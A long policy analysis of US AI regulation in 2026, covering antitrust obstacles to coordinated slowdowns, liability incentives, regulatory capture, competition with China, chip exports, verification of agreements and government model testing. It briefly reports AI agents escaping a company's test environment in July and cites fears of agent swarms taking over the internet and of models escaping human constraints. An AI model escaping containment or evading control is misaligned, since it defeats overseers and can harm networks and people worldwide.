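Companies that agree to slow AI development for safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition led to dangerous work. The justices rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but companies could face years of litigation before finding out. If they lost, they would owe three times whatever the slowdown had cost their subscribers.

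On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Filing a suit doesn't prove there was an agreement, and public statements of support don't necessarily amount to one. But a company that planned to sign an actual agreement would have to expect more such suits.

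Antitrust law usually lets companies share safety research and develop common tests, as long as they don't use the meetings to settle prices or release dates. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) carried a debate in November over whether existing law is good enough or companies need clearer guidance from the agencies.

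Antitrust guidance would help with shared tests, but less with a joint limit on training, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. An existing law, the Defense Production Act, might protect such a limit. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. However, an agreement to hold products back would stretch a law that Congress wrote mainly to increase supply.

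Companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the administration calls "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law out of the way "so you can form a cartel".

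The suspicion is sensible, because a private agreement to hold back products could easily become a way to keep prices high, and the companies would be choosing their own limits. That is a reason to oppose an antitrust exemption, but a law could slow the companies without one. Felstead explains that if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. If an administration rejects both the exemption and the law, each of the two labs remains free to slow down but is still better off racing.

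### Does the fear of lawsuits slow anyone down?

In the same post of 13 September, Sacks told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He meant to criticize their motives, but his remark also suggests how a market could make AI safer without a new agency. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a financial reason to find out which precautions work and to take them, so officials don't need to know which ones work.

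The Patriot Post adds that liability is fairer to small firms, because an audit costs roughly the same for a company of any size, while liability grows with the harm a product does.

In the two-lab example, liability can change the result completely. The table shows the first lab's payoff when courts impose an expected liability of 0, 1.5 or 3 on any lab that races.

| First lab | Second lab | No liability | Liability of 1.5 | Liability of 3 |
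|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

With a liability of 3, each lab does better by slowing down whatever the other does, so both slow down without an agreement or a regulator. With a liability of 1.5, each lab does better by copying the other, so they slow down if each trusts the other to and race if not. In this example, liability has to exceed 2 before slowing down is always the better choice, and below 1 it doesn't change what either lab does.

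So Sacks's argument depends on how much a lab expects to pay, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the chance that victims win in court and by what the lab can pay. Suppose each point in the example is worth $10 billion, and racing carries a 5% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, or 5 points, which would be more than enough to make both labs slow down if they expected to pay for all of it. But if victims would win only half the time, and the lab would run out of money after paying $200 billion, its expected liability is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $5 billion, or half a point, so both labs race.

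Legal scholars have long worried about both of these gaps. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School argued in the 1980s that safety regulation has the advantage over liability when an injurer cannot pay for all the harm or is likely to escape a suit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote in 2024 that ordinary compensation cannot deter the worst AI disasters, because no company could pay for them and the courts might not be working afterwards. He proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. He would also hold developers liable even when they had been careful, and require them to carry insurance.

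Limited liability makes the shortfall worse, since shareholders can lose only what they invested. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims. Anthropic is much larger and was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). But that valuation depends on expected future profits, and a disaster would destroy many of them just as the claims arrived.

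Liability would also be hard to prove, particularly in the cyberattack Sacks described. Victims would have to show which company's model the attackers used, that the developer had been careless or the model defective, and that this caused their losses. The developer would hold most of the evidence. It would also blame the criminals and argue that it could not have foreseen what they did. Many states bar negligence claims for financial losses without injury or property damage, and a botnet that shut down online shops for a week could cause enormous losses of that kind.

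The law is still developing, and parts of it favour victims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability case proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. A 2024 primer on tort law from the research organisation RAND concluded that careless AI developers could face considerable liability, but that courts might apply the existing rules in quite different ways.

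Officials who want to rely on liability could strengthen it, but in its March 2026 framework for legislation, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Most liability law is state law, so this provision could weaken the exposure that Sacks cited, depending on how Congress wrote it. Insurers could also encourage caution by charging more for risky practices, but in late 2025 several American insurers were seeking to exclude AI claims from business policies.

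Liability probably encourages companies to take care over common harms, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, where the victim can identify a single company that can pay. It is weakest for the rare, enormous disasters that Amodei worries about. Even a perfect liability system would depend on each lab's own estimate of the risk, and a lab that agrees with Trump that disaster "won't happen" would expect to pay nothing.

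### Would rules protect the companies that want them?

Sacks's most persistent charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided for 40 years which airlines could fly between American cities and did not approve a single new major airline in that time. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same case against Amodei, whose company has an obvious interest in the rules he recommends.

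On 30 November 2026 Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's second essay. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially when a lab's product is "a single model family". He argued that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

If an audit cost $5 million per model, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, could easily afford it. A firm with $50 million in sales that adapts 40 models for hospitals and banks would owe $200 million. A badly drafted law could treat that firm as a frontier developer because it started from someone else's very large model, even if its own changes took only a few hours.

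Kahn reports that Amodei had answered the general charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Amodei's November plan also concerns frontier models, so most custom models should fall outside it. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about some small models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption for small models would therefore leave that risk in place.

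The effect of a safety law depends on which models it covers. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said this is about one-hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models. The threshold is also a tenth of Biden's, and lower than outside estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

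Rough arithmetic supports him. The kind of chip most developers used in 2024 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. If it rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, and 10²⁷ cost about $1.4 billion. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and newer chips make the same run cheaper every year. Unless the bill also exempts companies with low revenue, it would eventually cover many firms far from the frontier.

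But Sacks conceded in the same October post that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A higher threshold that an agency could raise over time, together with a revenue exemption, would address much of his objection, but not all of it, because he also fears that a few companies and the government would control the technology. Kahn quotes him as saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

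Some of the companies' harshest critics share Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, while matching the salary would make them dependent on money from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

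Karpf wants the government to enforce rules that the industry did not write. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Hanley and Rao oppose the antitrust exemption and propose another structure for safety talks.

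These critics have the stronger argument. The danger of regulatory capture is a reason to pay evaluators from public funds, bar them for a few years from taking jobs with companies they have inspected, and give small firms a say in the rules. Leaving safety to the companies does not avoid the danger, since a company that writes, interprets and enforces its own safety policy has more control over that policy than it would have over any regulator.

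### Rules that come too early

Vance warned in Paris that regulation could kill a growing industry. Sacks made a more practical version of this argument in August, when he said a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. Testing and approval would delay models while the technology moved on.

Legislators also have to define what they regulate. Lawfare points out that many state and federal bills treat AI as static and uniform, and that their definitions may not fit future models. For example, a law that covers models based on the number of operations used to train them could miss a model that becomes dangerous because its developer gives it better tools or lets it work longer on each problem. Once companies have organised around a bad definition, they may resist changing it.

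The history of drug regulation offers evidence for both sides. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked, and the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half. Patients who would have benefited from the missing drugs could not know it. But Congress acted after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Few American families suffered, because Frances Kelsey, a federal reviewer, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

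Amodei takes the harm from delay seriously. In his September essay he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If future AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a rule that delayed it by four months would lead to around 333,000 deaths. The AI Futures Project's model gives about that much delay for a 60-day wait. If the disaster that people fear would kill 100 million, the rule would have to reduce its probability by a third of one percentage point to offset those deaths. These numbers are invented, but they show that this argument depends on the first one. The delay is worth accepting for someone who thinks slower development would cut the risk by even one percentage point, but not for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

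The length of the queue depends mostly on how many models need approval. Ten teams that each spent 60 days on a model could test about 60 a year, probably enough for the major releases of a handful of frontier companies. If the law covered 3,000 custom models, the last would wait about 50 years. Sacks is right to fear a queue under a broad law, but a narrow law need not cause a long wait.

Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, answers the broader complaint with examples from other industries. He quotes a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic, and adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but not that legislators can write good rules for frontier AI, because inspectors have long known what makes a kitchen dangerous.

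Waiting for better knowledge carries its own risk, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control while nobody yet knows its effects, but by the time they are clear, so many people depend on it that it is hard to control. Legislators can reduce the risk of acting early by giving a law an expiry date, letting an agency update its thresholds, and starting with reports and tests that would inform the government. The argument for waiting is strong against detailed technical requirements but weak against a duty to report a large training run, because that duty fixes very few details that could become outdated.

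### A "high IQ" president

Trump has presented his own leadership as an alternative to regulation. In September he wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", Garekar reports.

The serious argument behind the boast is that Congress is slow and nobody can list in advance every way an AI model might become dangerous. A president can take advice from intelligence agencies, act within hours, and reverse a mistake without a vote. The administration has already used existing law to block two Anthropic models, and Garekar takes this as proof that the White House has a "kill switch" on national security.

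A president needs to know about a danger before he can stop it. Trump cancelled the requirement that companies report large training runs and test results, and the agents that escaped in July were in a company's test environment, not in a product that officials could examine. He also needs legal authority, and his existing powers were written for other purposes. They may let him restrict a product's export but not stop a company from training its successor.

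The president would also have to believe the warning. A president who has publicly called the risk a hoax might wait for more proof than a cautious official would, and his advisers would know that bad news was unwelcome. With no legal test of when a model is too dangerous, a president could also block one because its developer had criticised him, and the company would struggle to show that the decision was unfair.

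Trump's term runs until January 2029, which covers the whole period in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet. If a company trained such agents in 2027 under the federal rules of December 2026, Trump would learn of it beforehand only if the company volunteered the information, an employee spoke up, or an intelligence agency found out.

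## Does competition with China rule out slowing down?

China is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI development. After Amodei's September essay he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. In full, the argument runs:

1. The country that leads in AI will have the strongest economy and armed forces.
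2. China is close behind the United States.
3. If American developers slow down, China will take the lead.
4. So American developers must not slow down.

### Does leading in AI decide who is powerful?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last, and why a better model should matter more than factories, energy, engineers and allies.

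Some historical evidence supports him. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in 2024 that countries gained power in past industrial revolutions mainly by spreading a general technology, such as electricity, through their economies, and much less by inventing it first. If AI follows that pattern, a six-month lead in models matters less than how many firms make good use of older ones.

AI could differ from electricity in two ways. First, a lead of a few months can matter a lot in cybersecurity, because whoever finds a software flaw first can fix it or use it to attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Second, if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a very large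 one.

Bauschard has a good reply to the second point, asking why we should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else a country has. Trump's slogan is most convincing in the same scenario where Amodei thinks developers are most likely to lose control, and a country gains little by being first to build a system it can't control.

### How far behind is China?

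The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. It also finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

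Other measures give quite different impressions. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That comparison uses Arena, a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Nobody can convert 2.7% into a lead in months, and voters may hardly notice differences that matter on harder work.

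How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones depends heavily on the test. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, appeared in July 2026, analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Days later, American and British government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of their tests checks whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

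Public tests also don't cover the stronger models that American companies have built but not released. The lead may therefore be longer than seven months, though it would disappear immediately if someone stole those models' weights.

The gap is wider in chips. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but he gives no measurement. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans and projected output. He estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

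China is far ahead of the United States in electricity. By official figures, it generated about 10,000 TWh in 2024, compared with about 4,400 TWh in the United States, and added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 50. Much of the Chinese addition was solar and wind, which run well below their rated output. Even so, China's electricity use grew by more than 600 TWh in 2024, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

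China's plentiful electricity partly makes up for its weaker chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system with 72, while using nearly four times the electricity. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than it can make advanced chips. American developers can get advanced chips more easily than electricity, as the delays in connecting data centres to the grid show.

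### How long is the slowdown?

The third step of Trump's argument leaves out how long the slowdown would last. If Chinese developers keep up their present pace whatever Americans do, each month of progress that American developers give up shortens their lead by a month. The table uses Epoch AI's shortest, average and longest gaps.

| Progress given up | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
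|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 13 months ahead |
| 4 months (the modelled effect of a 60-day wait per model) | Level | 3 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| 6 months (half speed for a year) | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 8 months ahead |
| 12 months (a one-year halt) | 8 months behind | 5 months behind | 2 months ahead |
| 24 months (a two-year halt) | 20 months behind | 17 months behind | 10 months behind |

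If the United States slows down for less time than its lead over China, it loses part of that lead but stays ahead. If the slowdown would last longer than the lead, the United States has to end it early, accept second place or persuade China to slow down too. The third step in Trump's argument is therefore false for short delays and probably true for long ones that China doesn't match.

Even a short delay would reduce the US advantage over China. At METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, a seven-month lead means US models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as Chinese models can, compared with 1.7 times for a three-month lead.

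The table probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers also learn from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as training material. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, but if copying accounts for even part of China's progress, slower American releases would slow China somewhat too.

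Officials also can't consistently claim that China is both far behind and close to catching up. If China is many years behind, the United States has plenty of room to slow down. If China is only weeks behind, a unilateral US slowdown is risky, but racing can't keep the United States safely ahead for long either, which strengthens the case for an agreement.

### Why sell chips to a rival?

The administration's own decisions could shorten the US lead. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit American export limits, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which can do more than six times as many operations a second as the H20. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to *Nvidia halts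 H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. A congressional committee's report highlighted four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing.

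If all 900,000 chips were H200s and one developer could connect them, they would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of those used for today's leading models, would take roughly a month.

Far fewer chips have arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was itself limiting imports. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under case-by-case Chinese licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Their American licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

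Critics in Washington wanted to deny Chinese developers computing power. They complain that if the race with China is too important for American companies to wait 60 days between models, it makes no sense to sell China the equipment it lacks most.

The administration replies that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers addicted to that technology. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Dependence has some value, since programmers who learn Nvidia's software find it hard to switch, and a supplier can cut off future deliveries.

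But this plan works only if China buys the chips, and China's leaders seem to have understood the plan. They restricted imports while Chinese chipmakers took over the market, and Bessent himself reports "a paucity of orders". The sales have probably strengthened Chinese AI less than critics feared, but they have done little to make China dependent on US chips.

In November the administration changed course. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Days later the Commerce Department published a rule on remote access. Until then, Chinese companies could go to other countries to rent chips they were not allowed to import. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the rule to the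 Treasury and the National Security Council.

Tang (2026) writes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because of the risk of diversion. The next day, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China even though it still had permission (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

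### Three ways to deal with the race

Amodei agrees with Trump that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would slow AI development in the United States, maintain export controls and try to coordinate with China. In his September essay, he argues that coordinating the pace of development would give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

That works for a delay of a few months. It works less well for the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, because a delay that long would put China ahead, given Epoch AI's average gap. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the US lead, but only gradually, because Chinese developers keep the chips they already have. For a delay of more than several months, Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation almost as much as his critics' plans do.

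The AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause and an international deal because, as Lifland argues, the American lead over China is far too short for the safety work. If talks failed, the group would also look for ways to slow China down.

The difficulty with this approach is how long talks could take. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for two and a half years before signing their first strategic arms limits in 1972. If AI talks took as long and China kept building, an American pause lasting until they ended would be more than four times as long as a seven-month lead. American developers would have to resume work long before then, unless both sides first accepted a short freeze that they could verify quickly.

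Trump opposes any slowdown in AI development. Sacks opposes a coordinated or compulsory slowdown but would accept one that a company chose for itself. If a delay of some months would let China take the lead, that is true whether a company chooses the delay or a law requires it. Sacks's position is consistent only if another American company keeps the lead, and in that case one company's slowdown would make AI development hardly any safer.

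Refusing to slow down makes sense for someone who thinks that losing control of AI is very unlikely and that falling behind China would be disastrous. For anyone less sure, competition with China is a reason to keep any slowdown shorter than the US lead until China agrees to a limit on AI development.

### How could each side check an agreement?

Neither country would keep to a limit for long if it suspected the other of cheating. Amodei has compared a cap on the speed of frontier AI to the Soviet-American arms talks, according to Li Yuhua (2026) in a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu. The two sides checked compliance with their 1972 agreement mostly by satellite, because missile silos could be counted in the images. Satellite images can also show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

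A check on training would need several steps:

1. Both countries define what they are limiting. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected them to start with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.
2. Each side declares its chips and large data centres. The other compares the list with factory output, sales records, satellite images and electricity use.
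3. Inspectors find out what the chips are doing. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on. The developer hands over a record of the training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether the results match the snapshots.
4. Both sides settle in advance what happens if one of them cheats.

Large training runs are the easiest to detect. A typical 2024 chip can perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ operations lasting 100 days needs about 290,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 400 megawatts, as much as a small city. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same 100 days needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and a government could hide it in an ordinary industrial building.

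Better training methods also make a fixed limit weaker every year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, the 400-megawatt run would need 50 megawatts two years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and cheating would get easier each time.

A cap on computing power for AI research, which the AI Futures Project prefers, would be harder still to check, because agents writing research code look much like agents writing any other code. Any declaration would omit smuggled chips and chips made secretly in China. The November rule on end users gives Washington more information about some rented chips abroad, but none about those inside China.

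Inspectors would also need access to places that both governments guard closely. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying promises about pacing. Under a 1987 missile treaty, which offers a precedent, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah and Americans lived beside one in Votkinsk. But an evaluator with an employee's access to an AI company could learn a great deal about its methods, far more than a missile inspector learns about building missiles by counting crates.

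Verification could be imperfect and still work if each side could reliably detect a very large training run within a few weeks, because it could then respond before the other side gained much from cheating. That makes a temporary limit on the largest runs a realistic aim, though a lasting ban on superintelligence would be much harder to achieve.

### The hotline

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, have agreed on much less than that. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese government's statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On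 AI* (2026), uses "AI".

Neither government has explained which incidents would prompt a warning or what the warning would contain, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). An escape like the one in July is an obvious candidate, because agents that reach the open internet can attack computers in any country, and the victims might wrongly blame a government.

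*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

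These agreements don't slow AI development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But the agreements show that he can bargain with China over AI risks while competing with it, and shared testing methods would be useful groundwork for a limit.

### What do the Chinese say?

During his September visit Xi stressed the duty to always keep AI "under human control", according to Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026). In November *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think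 tank, called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

China also regulates AI more than Trump's argument suggests. Since 2023, companies have had to put public chatbots through a government security review, which deals largely with political content. On 3 November 2026, the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. These rules could cover loss of control over AI, but the agency has not said they would delay a powerful model.

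Many Chinese commentators distrust American motives. In July, state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, Asia Times reports. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries.

Li calls the September slowdown proposals a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in 206 BC where the host's adviser planned to have a guest killed. He thinks China would either join an American framework that preserves the American lead or be blamed for rejecting global safety. He expects a joint slowdown to rely on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, and fears that American industry standards would become the international rules for all three.

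He has a point about Amodei's plan, which asks China to accept limits while the United States keeps restricting its chips. A limit that freezes both countries where they are suits the leader better than the follower. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for looser export controls in return, the concession Amodei least wants to make. They would also want a say in the tests and their own inspectors in American data centres.

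## When has the government tested or restricted AI models?

CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, needs developers' consent to do so, and most of the administration's other oversight of frontier models also depends on their consent. In June 2026, however, a Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models off the market. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its own limits on military use.

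### The testing office

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. He wanted it to focus on competitiveness and security instead of what he saw as excessive regulation, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. Its new priorities were cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the abilities of foreign models.

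The government continued to test American models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the new administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

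Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. When an ordinary model refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to be done in classified settings.

CAISI can't demand a model or delay its release, and Congress has never given it permanent legal authority. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would grant that authority and authorise CAISI's funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned the next month after three months in the job, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

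By November the office was still tiny and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that the office had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found any problems.

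### The June 2026 order

In spring 2026, models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit large numbers of serious software flaws on their own. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* credits these models with changing the administration's mind about reviewing AI before release.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but did not because he thought it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar one on 2 June. The main change was that the government would see a model up to 30 days early instead of 90. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, calls this a minor win for the industry and Sacks.

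The text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
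3. If the model passes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

The order sets no consequences for a bad test result. A company could learn on day 30 that its model had the most dangerous hacking abilities the NSA had ever tested, and still release it on day 31. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for new models. The threshold measures only hacking ability, so being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, or resisting its developer's control, would not make a model qualify.

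Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it with companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it.

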